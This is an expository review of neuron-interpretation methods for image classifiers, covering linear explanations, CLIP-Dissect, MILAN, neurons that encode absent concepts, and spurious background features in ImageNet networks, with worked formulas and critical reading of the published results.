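Ke and colleagues point out that people learn words outside the vocabulary later than words in it, at an average age of 6.8 years compared with 5.0, according to adults' estimates. They suggest that the network, like an infant, develops a visual understanding before it has the words. But parents talking to a baby use words that children learn early, so this difference would probably appear whatever the network had learned.

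A second network, trained on the same child's video but without speech, scored 77.96 per cent on the objects outside the first network's vocabulary, about the same as the one trained with the parents' speech. The speech seems to have contributed little to these detectors. It is harder to say how much the child's surroundings contributed, because Ke and colleagues had no access to the video and couldn't check whether the child had ever seen a calculator.

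## Birdhouses, ocarinas and missing things: what a neuron's top images leave out

One neuron in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to ocarinas, which are small clay flutes with finger holes, and less strongly to birdhouses, rodents and harmonicas. It belongs to layer 4, the network's last group of convolutional layers, and appears to be neuron 1439 of the 2,048 there. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, picked it at random, along with several others, to illustrate a method that describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

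$$s(x) = 5.03\,p_{\text{ocarina}} + 2.77\,p_{\text{birdhouse}} + 2.28\,p_{\text{rodent}} + 1.98\,p_{\text{harmonica}} + 0.52$$

Here $s(x)$ is the predicted activation for photograph $x$, averaged over the neuron's grid, and each $p$ is the probability that the photograph contains the thing named. If a photograph certainly contains an ocarina and nothing else on the list, the prediction is 5.03 + 0.52 = 5.55. It is 3.29 for a birdhouse, 2.80 for a rodent, 2.50 for a harmonica and 0.52 for a photograph with none of these.

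The neuron's weaker responses are easy to miss. Of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, the five that activate it most all produce activations above 5.3. The 4,500 photographs between the top 1 per cent and the top 10 per cent produce activations of only about 1.2 to 2.7. According to the formula, a typical harmonica falls in that range and a typical rodent just above it, so a researcher who looked only at the top 15 images might never see a harmonica.

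### Do dark holes unite them?

An ocarina has finger holes, a birdhouse has a round entrance, a harmonica has a row of openings, and a rodent has small dark eyes. So perhaps the neuron detects dark holes, or anything that looks like one. MILAN, an automatic labelling method, labelled the neuron "Animals and things with black dots", which supports the guess.

Other evidence is less favourable. Oikarinen and Weng also fitted a formula using ImageNet's own class names and broader categories. Its largest weights are for birdhouses (2.26), slot machines (1.17), wind instruments (1.12) and rodents (0.90). Slot machines have coin slots, but their lights and symbols are far more conspicuous. Neither formula includes Dalmatians or ladybirds, which are covered in dark spots and have their own ImageNet classes. Their omission isn't decisive, because the method leaves out concepts that add little to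 the prediction's accuracy.

Dark spots probably contribute to the response without being enough to cause it. One could test this by filling in the finger holes in a photograph of an ocarina and measuring how far the activation falls. A picture of black dots on a plain card would show whether the spots have any effect by themselves.

### How CLIP-Dissect and MILAN choose a label

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduced the tool that Ke and colleagues used on the network trained on a child's view. The tool compares a neuron's activations with CLIP's scores for a long list of words. In its usual setting, it uses only the 100 photographs that most activate the neuron. A word scores high if CLIP matches it to those photographs more than to photographs in general.

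CLIP scores the whole photograph, so the label may describe a scene when the neuron responds to one part of it. In a ResNet-18 trained on places, CLIP-Dissect labels neuron 483 "kayaking", while Network Dissection labels it "water". This appears to be the same neuron that Mu and Andreas described as responding to water that isn't blue. Nearly all kayaking photographs contain water, and much of it is green or brown, so "kayaking" fits the photographs but doesn't identify what the neuron responds to.

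MILAN writes a phrase instead of choosing a word. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a small network on descriptions that people had written for groups of image regions. Given the regions of the top 15 images that activate a neuron, which we can call $E$, it looks for the description $d$ with the highest pointwise mutual information:

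$$\text{pmi}(d;E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The term $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that someone would describe these regions with $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability of the same description for any neuron. Subtracting $\log p(d)$ favours specific phrases. In an invented example, "animals" has a probability of 0.3 for these regions and 0.1 in general, so it scores log 3, or 1.1. "Animals and things with black dots" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0002, so it scores log 100, or 4.6, and wins even though people would use it less often. MILAN's labels can still be vague. *CLIP-Dissect* describes a neuron for buses that one version of MILAN labelled "vehicles".

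For the ocarina neuron, one of the two single-word methods, CLIP-Dissect or Network Dissection, produced "ceramic". Most ocarinas are ceramic, but birdhouses usually aren't and rodents never are. The methods disagree even more about two other neurons in layer 4:

| Method | A neuron for crustaceans, or perhaps hands | A neuron for aquariums, or perhaps displays |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | lobster | aquarium |
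| Network Dissection | hand | screen |
| MILAN | Human hands | Digital signs and fire signs |
| Linear explanation (rounded weights) | seafood (4.0), crustacean (3.8), wind instrument (3.5) | fluorescent (5.4), diving (4.9), aquarium (4.4), darkness (4.0), digital clock (3.4) |

Network Dissection and MILAN both use the part of the image where the neuron is active, and for the crustacean neuron both found hands. People hold lobsters for photographs and play wind instruments with their hands, so the neuron may respond to hands. Or it may respond to a row of finger-like shapes, which would include a lobster's legs. Showing it a picture of a lobster on a plate, with no person present, would help decide between these explanations. For the aquarium neuron, the words "fluorescent" and "darkness" suggest that it responds to something bright against a dark background, which would cover both fish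 tanks and digital clocks.

### Fitting the weights

A linear explanation has the general form

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in photograph $x$ and $w_i$ is the concept's weight. The published explanations also include a constant. To find the weights, the method first needs the probability of every concept in every photograph.

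These can come from human labels, in which case each is simply 0 or 1. The ocarina formula instead uses SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP. SigLIP turns the photograph into one list of numbers, $v$, and the name of the concept into another, $t_i$. Oikarinen and Weng convert the match between them to a probability:

$$P(c_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a\,(t_i \cdot v \,+\, b)}}$$

They chose $a$ and $b$ to make the probabilities match ImageNet's labels as closely as possible. The formula calculates each concept's probability separately, so a photograph of a mouse in a birdhouse can have a high probability for both "rodent" and "birdhouse". A softmax would make the probabilities add up to 1, so they couldn't both be high.

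They began with 8,438 possible concepts, consisting of class names, the names of regions that people had marked in photographs, and common English nouns. They then fitted the weights for each neuron in three steps:

1. On 70 per cent of the photographs, find the weights that minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual activations, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. As in a sparse autoencoder, the penalty pushes most of them to zero.
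2. Build a shorter formula from the concepts with the highest weights. At each stage, try ten of them and add the one that improves the prediction most on another 10 per cent of the photographs. Stop when no concept raises the correlation by more than 0.02, or when there are ten concepts.
3. Fit the weights of the chosen concepts again, without the penalty.

For neurons in ResNet-50's layer 4, the finished formulas averaged 4.68 concepts. Unlike the top-image methods, this method is meant to predict the neuron's activation for every photograph in the fitting set, including those that barely activate the neuron.

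A formula can still list what a neuron responds to without showing what connects those things. In ViT-L/32, a classifier with a different design called a vision transformer, the method found a neuron that responds to military ships, military aircraft and bald eagles. The link might be a plain background of sea or sky, or it might be the style of American military photographs, and the weights would be the same in either case.

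### Predicting activations on unseen photographs

Oikarinen and Weng score an explanation by using it to predict activations on the remaining 20 per cent of the photographs, which were held out from the fitting. This method is called simulation. A second, larger SigLIP network estimates which concepts are present, so that errors specific to the first network don't automatically improve the score. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the actual values, and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

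The following example uses the real ocarina formula but invented activations:

| Photograph | Linear prediction | Prediction from "ocarina" alone | Invented activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocarina | 5.55 | 1 | 5 |
| Birdhouse | 3.29 | 0 | 4 |
| Hamster | 2.80 | 0 | 3 |
| Harmonica | 2.50 | 0 | 2 |
| Lorry | 0.52 | 0 | 1 |

The linear predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the activations. "Ocarina" alone has a correlation of 0.71, because it identifies the strongest response but doesn't distinguish a birdhouse from a lorry. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the correlation, so it doesn't matter that the one-word prediction never exceeds 1.

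Real scores are much lower. Across all the neurons in ResNet-50's layer 4, linear explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 when based on SigLIP and 0.29 when based on labels. The averages were 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.09 for MILAN. An explanation with a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation.

A formula with four or five concepts may have an unfair advantage over a single word, which could explain part of the difference. But the method also did well in a vision transformer, where its formulas averaged only 1.82 concepts and it scored 0.35, compared with 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect. Its score also benefited from using SigLIP networks as both the simulator and the explainer. When Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP as the simulator instead, the score for ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30. CLIP-Dissect's score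 fell too, from 0.19 to 0.17, and the order of the methods stayed the same.

In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's actual activations with the predicted ones, left the rest of the network alone, and measured how much the network's error changed on each photograph. A score of 1 would mean the error didn't change, and 0 would mean the predictions were no better than always using the neuron's average activation. The best method scored only 0.07, compared with 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen and Weng say the explanations or the simulator could be at fault, but they think much of the problem is that many neurons have no simple explanation.

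Researchers more often ask people whether a label fits the top images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes the score as the fraction of those images that contain the concept. A label that is too broad can score very well. For example, "object" would fit every top image of the ocarina neuron, but it doesn't help predict which objects activate the neuron.

To avoid this problem, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues asked people about photographs from the whole range of activations (*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, 2025). This is difficult because most concepts are rare and paid online raters were wrong 13 per cent of the time. At that rate, if 50 of 50,000 photographs contained an ocarina, a single rater would correctly identify about 44 of them and wrongly report an ocarina in about 6,500 others.

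The researchers reduced the problem by combining several people's answers and by choosing mainly photographs that were likely to affect the correlation, then correcting for the uneven selection. They estimated that this cut the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. Linear explanations did best overall, ahead of newer methods based on language models. Two of the researchers had invented linear explanations, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful. Still, the human ratings are evidence that the earlier result wasn't only agreement between similar AI models.

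### Most of the effect comes from moderate activations

Predicting moderate activations is worth the trouble only if they affect the network's answers. To find out whether they do, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero in turn. For every test photograph $x$, they measured the neuron's impact as

$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2}$$

Here $\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x)$ is what the neuron adds to the network's accuracy on the photograph, as a fraction of its total accuracy, and $\Delta L_k(x)$ is what the neuron adds to the error, as a fraction of the total error. A positive impact means the neuron helps. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly each activated the neuron and calculated how much of the total impact came from the top of the ranking. They ignored the sign of the impact, so harmful effects counted as much as helpful ones.

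Subtracting their cumulative figures for layer 4 from one another gives the share of each range:

| Photographs, ranked by activation | Share of photographs | Share of the neuron's effect | Effect per photograph, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 10 times |
| 0.2% to 2% | 1.8% | 12% | 6.4 times |
| 2% to 10% | 8% | 26% | 3.2 times |
| 10% to 50% | 40% | 45% | 1.1 times |
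| Lower half | 50% | 15% | 0.3 times |

CLIP-Dissect uses the top 0.2 per cent, which is 100 photographs. Each has about ten times the average effect, but together they account for only 2 per cent of the total. The 15 photographs that MILAN uses account for 0.3 per cent. Most of the effect therefore comes from photographs that these methods leave out.

Oikarinen and Weng describe the impact as spread "quite evenly across all inputs", which is too strong for late layers. The top tenth of the photographs produce 39 per cent of the effect in layer 4 but only 15 per cent in layer 1, so strong activations matter more near the output.

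Setting a neuron to zero also exaggerates the importance of ordinary photographs. The ocarina formula predicts an activation of 0.52 even when none of the four things is present. Removing this constant can change the network's answer, but it contains no information about the photograph. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average instead would measure only the effect of departures from that average. The strongest responses would then probably account for more than 2 per cent, though it is hard to guess how much more.

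Neuron 136 in the same layer shows why the moderate range can matter. Its formula begins with 2.78 snowmobile + 2.60 ski + 1.97 sled, and its top images make it look like a snow detector. Oikarinen and Weng divided its activations into eight equal ranges and calculated which classes made up each one. Snow and skiing dominated the high ranges, while dogs and similar animals dominated the lower ones. CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and Network Dissection all missed the dogs.

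About 6,000 of the test photographs show dogs, far more than show snowmobiles, skis or sleds, so a weaker response to dogs can affect more of the network's answers. The neuron may be polysemantic, or it may respond to dogs because many photographs of huskies and similar breeds include snow. If snow is the reason, photographs of the same breeds indoors shouldn't activate it. Moderate activations don't always reveal a second meaning. Neuron 140, for example, responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different levels.

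### A neuron that responds to what isn't there

All of these labels name things that a photograph contains. But a neuron can also have a higher activation because something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied this effect. In their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers its activation:

$$f([x, C=1]) < f([x, C=0])$$

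Here $f$ is the neuron's activation, $x$ is the rest of the image, and $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. If adding an ocarina to the image doesn't change a neuron's activation, the neuron doesn't encode the absence of ocarinas.

Their simplest trained example is a small network that sorts images into those with a green pixel and those without. Every image also contains 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The "no green pixel" output has a positive weight from a neuron for red and blue, and a negative weight from a neuron for green.

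Suppose, for illustration, that each red or blue pixel adds 1 to that output and each green pixel subtracts 20. An image with ten red and blue pixels gives 10, and adding a green pixel changes the total to −10. The negative weight has to be large because one green pixel must outweigh as many as 12 others. The number of red and blue pixels doesn't help to separate the two kinds of image, but without those pixels the output couldn't rise when green is absent.

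### Why the usual methods miss it

In this example, the top images contain 12 red and blue pixels and no green, so a researcher would probably conclude that the output counts red and blue pixels. The images don't show that the absence of green matters, because thousands of other things are missing from them too. Ordinary feature visualization has the same problem because it adds whatever raises the activation, which here means adding red and blue and leaving out green.

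An attribution map, which marks how much each pixel contributed to a result, doesn't help either if the researcher makes it only for images of the right class, because none of those images has a green pixel to mark.

Linear explanations miss most suppression for a different reason. They use activations recorded after the network replaces negative totals with zero, so a photograph that strongly suppresses the neuron looks the same as one that has no effect on it.

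Hesse and colleagues made two changes to the usual methods. First, they looked for the input that gives a neuron the lowest total before negative values become zero:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x z_j(x)$$

Here $z_j$ is neuron $j$'s total. In the green-pixel network, the input that minimizes the "no green" output shows green. For the larger networks, patches of real photographs were searched for the lowest totals.

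They also made attribution maps for a class using images from other classes. For example, to find what counts against "no green pixel", they made a map for that answer on an image with a green pixel. The green pixel has a negative value in this map. Attribution maps can be noisy, so this value alone doesn't prove suppression, and they recommend using both methods together.

Neither calculation is new. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already produced images that minimise a neuron's activation. Hesse and colleagues go further by interpreting these images as evidence about which concepts the neuron treats as absent. But suppression doesn't always serve a purpose. In the same small network, red pixels suppress the output for "green pixel", even though both kinds of image contain similar numbers of red pixels.

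### Border Collies without Leonbergers

The larger test used three classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each neuron in the last layer before the class scores, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a patch, 48 pixels square, into a random corner. The table gives the average activations:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
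|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowers the average activation by 10 per cent and a least activating patch lowers it by 68 per cent. In ResNet-50, the reductions are about 11 and 83 per cent. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the least activating patch has a smaller effect, but still a larger one than a random patch. This difference suggests that the content of the patch matters, not only the unnatural edge around it.

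The patch could lower the average over the grid by weakening the neuron's response to the original object, or by producing a very negative total in its own corner. ResNet-50 sets negative values to zero before averaging, so a negative corner wouldn't reduce the evidence for a class elsewhere in the photograph. Measuring the activation at the object's position, with and without the patch, would distinguish between these explanations.

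The researchers also tested logical labels such as "NOT blue". They pasted examples of the excluded concepts into images, which reduced the neurons' activation no more than pasting in a random patch did. "NOT" in such a label therefore means that the neuron tends to be active where the concept is absent, which can happen without the concept suppressing the neuron.

To see what the suppression is for, Hesse and colleagues chose neurons in ResNet-50 that were important for particular classes. They compared the patches from those classes that activated each neuron most with the patches that activated it least. One neuron responded to features of Border Collies and had its lowest activations for features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. They report the same pattern across neurons, with parts of one class activating a neuron and parts of a similar class suppressing it.

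For example, suppose the neuron has a weight of 0.8 from a Border Collie snout detector and −0.9 from a Leonberger snout detector.

| Photograph | Border Collie detector | Leonberger detector | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border Collie | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Border Collie with its snout partly hidden | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Leonberger | 3 | 5 | −2.1 | 0 |
| Lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

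The Leonberger partly activates the Border Collie detector because the breeds look somewhat alike. Without the negative weight, its total would be 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, higher than the 1.6 of the partly hidden Border Collie, so the neuron would give stronger evidence for a Border Collie when shown the wrong dog. With the negative weight, the partly hidden Border Collie still activates the neuron and the Leonberger doesn't. The Leonberger and the lorry both have a final activation of zero, but the rest of the table shows that only the Leonberger suppressed the neuron.

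One would expect training to produce this pattern, because it corrects the weights most when the network confuses two classes. The network rarely confuses a Border Collie with a lorry, so training does little to produce a negative weight for lorries. However, the evidence from ResNet-50 consists of examples, three of them illustrated. Hesse and colleagues argue that chance is unlikely to produce the pattern repeatedly, given how many pairs of classes there are. A count of how often the suppressing patches come from a closely related class would be more convincing.

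### Skin lesions without coloured patches

A stronger test is to train a network in a way that discourages it from using an absence, then see whether its mistakes change. Hesse and colleagues did this with photographs of skin lesions. In the original collection, coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions. They made the association perfect by adding a patch to every benign training photograph and to no malignant one.

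A network trained on these photographs relied almost entirely on the patch. When the researchers reversed the association in the test photographs, it correctly classified only 4 per cent of benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. An existing remedy penalises the network during training if the patch contributes to the answer "benign". But the network can still use the patch as evidence against "malignant", so the researchers also penalised that.

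| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty for both answers | 74% | 88% | 43% |

Adding the second penalty raised accuracy from 17 to 43 per cent on malignant lesions with a patch. This is good evidence that the network had learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy, since the penalty specifically targeted that association.

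After Hesse and colleagues applied their remedy, the network still misclassified 57 per cent of malignant lesions with a patch, compared with 12 per cent of those without one. They conclude that the remedy removes the bias because average accuracy on photographs without patches reached 81 per cent, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. But accuracy on those photographs doesn't measure whether a patch still misleads the network.

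## Sand, grass and watermarks: neurons that detect an object's surroundings

Neuron 870 in the penultimate layer of one ResNet-50 supports the class "fiddler crab" but responds to sand. Neuron 565 in the same layer supports "prairie chicken", a North American grouse, and responds to dry grass. *Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) identified neurons like these by asking people whether each one responded to the object or to something else. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) later generated images showing what these two respond to.

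Sand and dry grass are spurious features here, because they often appear with the animal in ImageNet's photographs but aren't part of it. A network that relies on them can do well on ImageNet and still fail to recognise a crab in a bucket.

### Choosing neurons and asking people about them

Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained network, meaning it learned from photographs altered slightly to mislead it. Earlier work had found that neurons in such networks are easier to interpret. Optimising an image to activate one of these neurons strongly also changes the image in ways people can recognise, instead of adding fine-grained noise.

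The penultimate layer has 2,048 neurons, too many to show people for every class. Singla and Feizi therefore ranked the neurons by their average contribution to the class's logit:

$$I_{ck} = w_{ck}\,\bar{a}_{ck}$$

Here $w_{ck}$ is again the neuron's weight to the class, and $\bar{a}_{ck}$ is the neuron's average activation over the training photographs that the network assigns to that class. For example, a neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.8, so it ranks above one with an average activation of 5 and a weight of 0.1, which contributes 0.5. They kept the top five neurons for each class.

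An earlier method looked for neurons whose activations correlate with the network's mistakes. The method can miss a spurious feature that usually leads to the right answer. If nearly every fiddler crab in the collection is on sand, a network that relies on sand to recognize the crabs will make few mistakes.

For each neuron, paid online workers saw the five photographs that activated it most among those the network assigned to the class. They also saw a heatmap of each photograph, with the neuron's most active region in red, and an amplified version, which the researchers had optimised to raise the neuron's activation. The amplified version helps when the red region covers two things. In one case, the red region covered a cougar and some wires, and the amplified images showed that the neuron was responding to the wires.

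The workers then decided whether the red region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of the five workers chose either of the last two, the neuron counted as spurious for that class.

The wording of the question affected the workers' answers. The first version defined a feature as spurious if removing it would not change the object's label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. In the final version, workers judged only whether the feature is part of the object.

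The study covered the 232 classes that two networks had classified most and least accurately. With five neurons per class, there were 1,160 neuron-class pairs. The workers judged 160 of these pairs (14 per cent) spurious, across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were spurious.

Five workers per pair would make 5,800 judgements. Singla and Feizi also state that 205 workers completed 5.66 tasks each on average, which comes to only 1,160. They probably divided the number of pairs by the number of workers and forgot that five people judged each pair. They quote the workers' reasons for two examples, and each example has five reasons, which supports the higher figure.

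The 14 per cent share applies only to the five highest-ranked neurons. Spurious neurons were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher up, so a longer list would probably contain a larger share of them. The workers also relied mainly on the heatmaps, using the word "highlighted" more than 1,200 times in their written reasons and "amplified" only 29 times. Their labels are therefore better evidence of where a neuron is active than of what it detects there.

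### Adding noise to the surroundings

To find out whether a network needs these regions, Singla and Feizi took, for each class and neuron, the 65 training photographs of that class that activated the neuron most. They first checked whether the neuron responded to the same thing in all 65 by showing workers heatmaps of the five that activated it most and the five that activated it least. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons, most workers agreed that the two sets showed the same thing.

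They then added random noise to the region where the neuron was active:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the photograph, $z$ is the noise, and $m$ is the heatmap, scaled from 0 to 1, so the most active places get the most noise. The experiment used $\sigma = 0.25$, which leaves the content recognisable. Blacking out the region would have been simpler, but the network had never trained on photographs with black patches, and the patches alone could have caused errors.

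An ordinary ResNet-50, trained without adversarial training, recognised about 95 per cent of the photographs of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to either of two regions in the surroundings, such as the water, lowered its accuracy on the selected photographs by 42 or 46 percentage points, but adding noise to parts of the bird, such as the head, lowered it by at most 5 points.

The same neuron can matter much more for one class than for another. Neuron 925 was spurious for five animals usually found in or near water, so it presumably responds to water. Adding noise to its region lowered accuracy by 42 points for drakes and 28 for hippopotamuses, but only 5 for black swans and 3 each for American coots and red-breasted mergansers. Yet this neuron contributes more than any other to "red-breasted merganser" in the adversarially trained network. A large average contribution in one network therefore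 doesn't show that the network, let alone a different one, depends on the neuron to classify images correctly.

There is also a problem with comparing surroundings and objects. The regions in the surroundings tend to be larger, so the same $\sigma$ adds more noise in total. Singla and Feizi repeated the test with stronger noise on the object, to make the totals about equal, and found "similar trends". Their figures for individual classes are more mixed:

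| Class | Loss from noise on surroundings | Loss from the same $\sigma$ on the object | Loss from a similar total of noise on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 46 points | 5 points | 17 points |
| Lycaenid (a butterfly) | 43 | 3 | 17 |
| House finch | 25 | 3 | 60 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 28 | 0 | 42 |
| Jacamar (a bird) | 22 | 0 | 38 |

The surroundings still matter more for drakes and lycaenids, but the object matters more for the other three classes. The comparison in the last column isn't completely fair either, because it concentrates the noise in a smaller area. The experiment shows that the network uses the surroundings, but whether it uses them more than the object depends on the class and on how the noise is measured.

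Across all the classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on the surroundings as from noise on the object. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between an object and its surroundings. They point out that ordinary training doesn't require networks to do so, since it rewards only the correct label.

### More sand, less sand

The amplified images often contain artificial patterns, which makes them hard to interpret. Augustin and colleagues instead used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates realistic images from text, to change a real photograph of a crab. They first found the settings with which the program reproduces the photograph. They then adjusted those settings to raise or lower the neuron's activation while keeping the crab the same. In simplified form, the objective for raising it is

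$$\max_x\; a_k(x) - \lambda\,\lVert S \odot (x - x_0)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_0$ is the original photograph, and $x$ is any image the program can generate. $S$ is 1 for pixels that belong to the crab and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty applies only to changes in the crab. To lower the activation, one reverses the sign of $a_k$.

Raising neuron 870 made the sand more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand. Neuron 565 had the same effect on the dry grass around a prairie chicken. The network's confidence in the correct class changed greatly, even though the animals changed little.

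This is a better test than a heatmap because it changes the surroundings and measures the effect. But the crab is still in the picture, so the test doesn't show that sand by itself can trigger the answer "fiddler crab", though Augustin and colleagues take it as strong evidence of this. Stable Diffusion also generates scenes that look natural, so besides changing the sand, it may have altered the light or added other things that go with a beach.

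Augustin and colleagues also measured how much of each neuron's activation came from outside the animal in the images that maximised it. The share was 86 per cent for the sand neuron and 82 per cent for the grass neuron. For neurons that Singla and Feizi's workers had attributed to the animals themselves, it was 50 per cent for the crab and 44 per cent for the prairie chicken. The difference is in the expected direction, but the comparison includes only eight neurons. As they acknowledge, the method inflates the share for every neuron, because it is designed to change the surroundings but not the animal.

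Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing that surroundings can be enough to determine the network's classification. The researchers took pictures of a fireboat and an alligator and strengthened a water-surface feature associated with "great white shark". This feature was a combination of neurons rather than a single neuron. The network then classified the pictures as "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

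### Why single neurons missed the bird feeder

The combinations come from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), which found that the five most important neurons for a class often respond to much the same photographs. For "hummingbird", none of the five detected bird feeders, which are visible in about 15 per cent of the class's training photographs. The 1,000 classes also share 2,048 neurons, so the same neuron may respond to part of the object in one class and to the surroundings in another.

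They therefore looked for the ways in which photographs of one class differ from one another. For each photograph, they listed every neuron's contribution to the class's logit, $w_{ck}a_k$, and subtracted the class average, $m_k$. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the lists vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The contribution of component $l$ to the logit is

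$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_k v_{lk}\Big)\sum_k v_{lk}\,\big(w_{ck}a_k(x) - m_k\big)$$

where $v_l$ is the component's direction. The logit equals the sum of all these contributions plus a constant.

For example, suppose a network has only two neurons, and a feeder in the image raises their contributions to "hummingbird" by 2.0 and 1.5 above the average. If the first component is (0.8, 0.6), the second sum is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.5. Multiplying this by 0.8 + 0.6 gives 3.5, the whole increase. The second component, (−0.6, 0.8), gives −0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, so the first component captures the feeder's full effect, which neither neuron does alone.

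For each class, they took the 128 components with the most variation and optimised an image for each, starting from plain grey. An image that starts from a photograph may contain a feeder only because the photograph did. They kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. One researcher inspected these for all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second checked the ones marked as spurious. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

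Neuhaus and colleagues report a higher count for the neuron-based method, 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but they used stricter criteria. They wanted only features that could trigger the prediction without the object, which they call harmful, so the optimised image had to show mainly the spurious feature.

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

To test this directly, Neuhaus and colleagues searched for real photographs that contain the spurious feature but not the object. They ranked the 9 million pictures in the OpenImages collection by the strength of the component and inspected the top ones. Four classifiers, three of them without adversarial training, labelled pictures of bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas.

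The classifiers mislabelled some pictures even though ImageNet has a class for the object shown. They labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", and many fountains with a water jet "fireboat". Water jets appear more often in photographs of fireboats than in photographs of fountains.

The researchers then chose 100 of the features and collected 75 photographs for each. For every feature, they measured how well a classifier's probability for the class separates these photographs from genuine test photographs of the class. The measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a random photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher score for "hummingbird" than a random photograph of a feeder alone. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the average over the 100 features:

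| Network | Training | Average AUC | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, adversarial | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger version of ImageNet first | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L/16 | Larger version of ImageNet first | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The larger version of ImageNet has about 21,000 classes, including bird feeders and eucalyptus. Networks pretrained on it did better, possibly because they had labels for some of the spurious features, but they still had the problem. These figures are several years old, and newer classifiers may score differently.

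The correction in the last column, called SpuFix, removes a spurious component's contribution whenever it is positive:

$$\text{logit}'_c = \text{logit}_c - \sum_{l \in \text{spurious}} \max(\alpha_l, 0)$$

It needs no retraining. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.6 points for the ResNet-50 and by no more than 0.1 for the other networks.

The scores describe hard cases, because the researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of their four classifiers misclassified it. The collection therefore can't show how often a bird feeder causes a network to make a mistake in ordinary use. The photographs are also probably harder for those four classifiers, which include the ResNet-50, than for others.

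### Errors that disappear with one neuron

Another way to study spurious features is to start from the network's mistakes. This is difficult in an ordinary network because every class score adds up thousands of contributions. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the neurons of a ResNet-50 but replaced the weights of its final layer. They fitted the new weights with a penalty on their size:

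$$\lambda \sum_k \Big(\tfrac{1-\beta}{2}\,w_k^2 + \beta\,\lvert w_k\rvert\Big)$$

As with linear explanations, the penalty pushes most weights to zero. The squared terms in the penalty help spread the remaining weight among neurons with similar responses. The new layer used 20 to 30 neurons per class instead of 2,048, and accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.2 per cent.

They also tested how much accuracy depends on the neurons with the largest weights. With only the ten largest weights for each class, the sparse network was still 69.8 per cent accurate, but the original network's accuracy fell to 58.5 per cent. Without those ten weights, the original network was still 55.2 per cent accurate. A network with adversarial training was 29.0 per cent accurate with only the ten largest weights and 34.7 per cent accurate with only the others. The top five neurons for "fiddler crab" are therefore only a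 small part of the evidence the network uses, although Singla and Feizi ranked neurons by contribution, not by weight alone.

In the sparse network, setting one neuron to zero corrected more than 30 per cent of the errors. Wong and colleagues then asked people whether these neurons had responded to something real. The participants saw a misclassified photograph and two optimised images, one for the top neuron of the wrong class and one for the top neuron of the correct class. They didn't know which optimised image belonged to which class.

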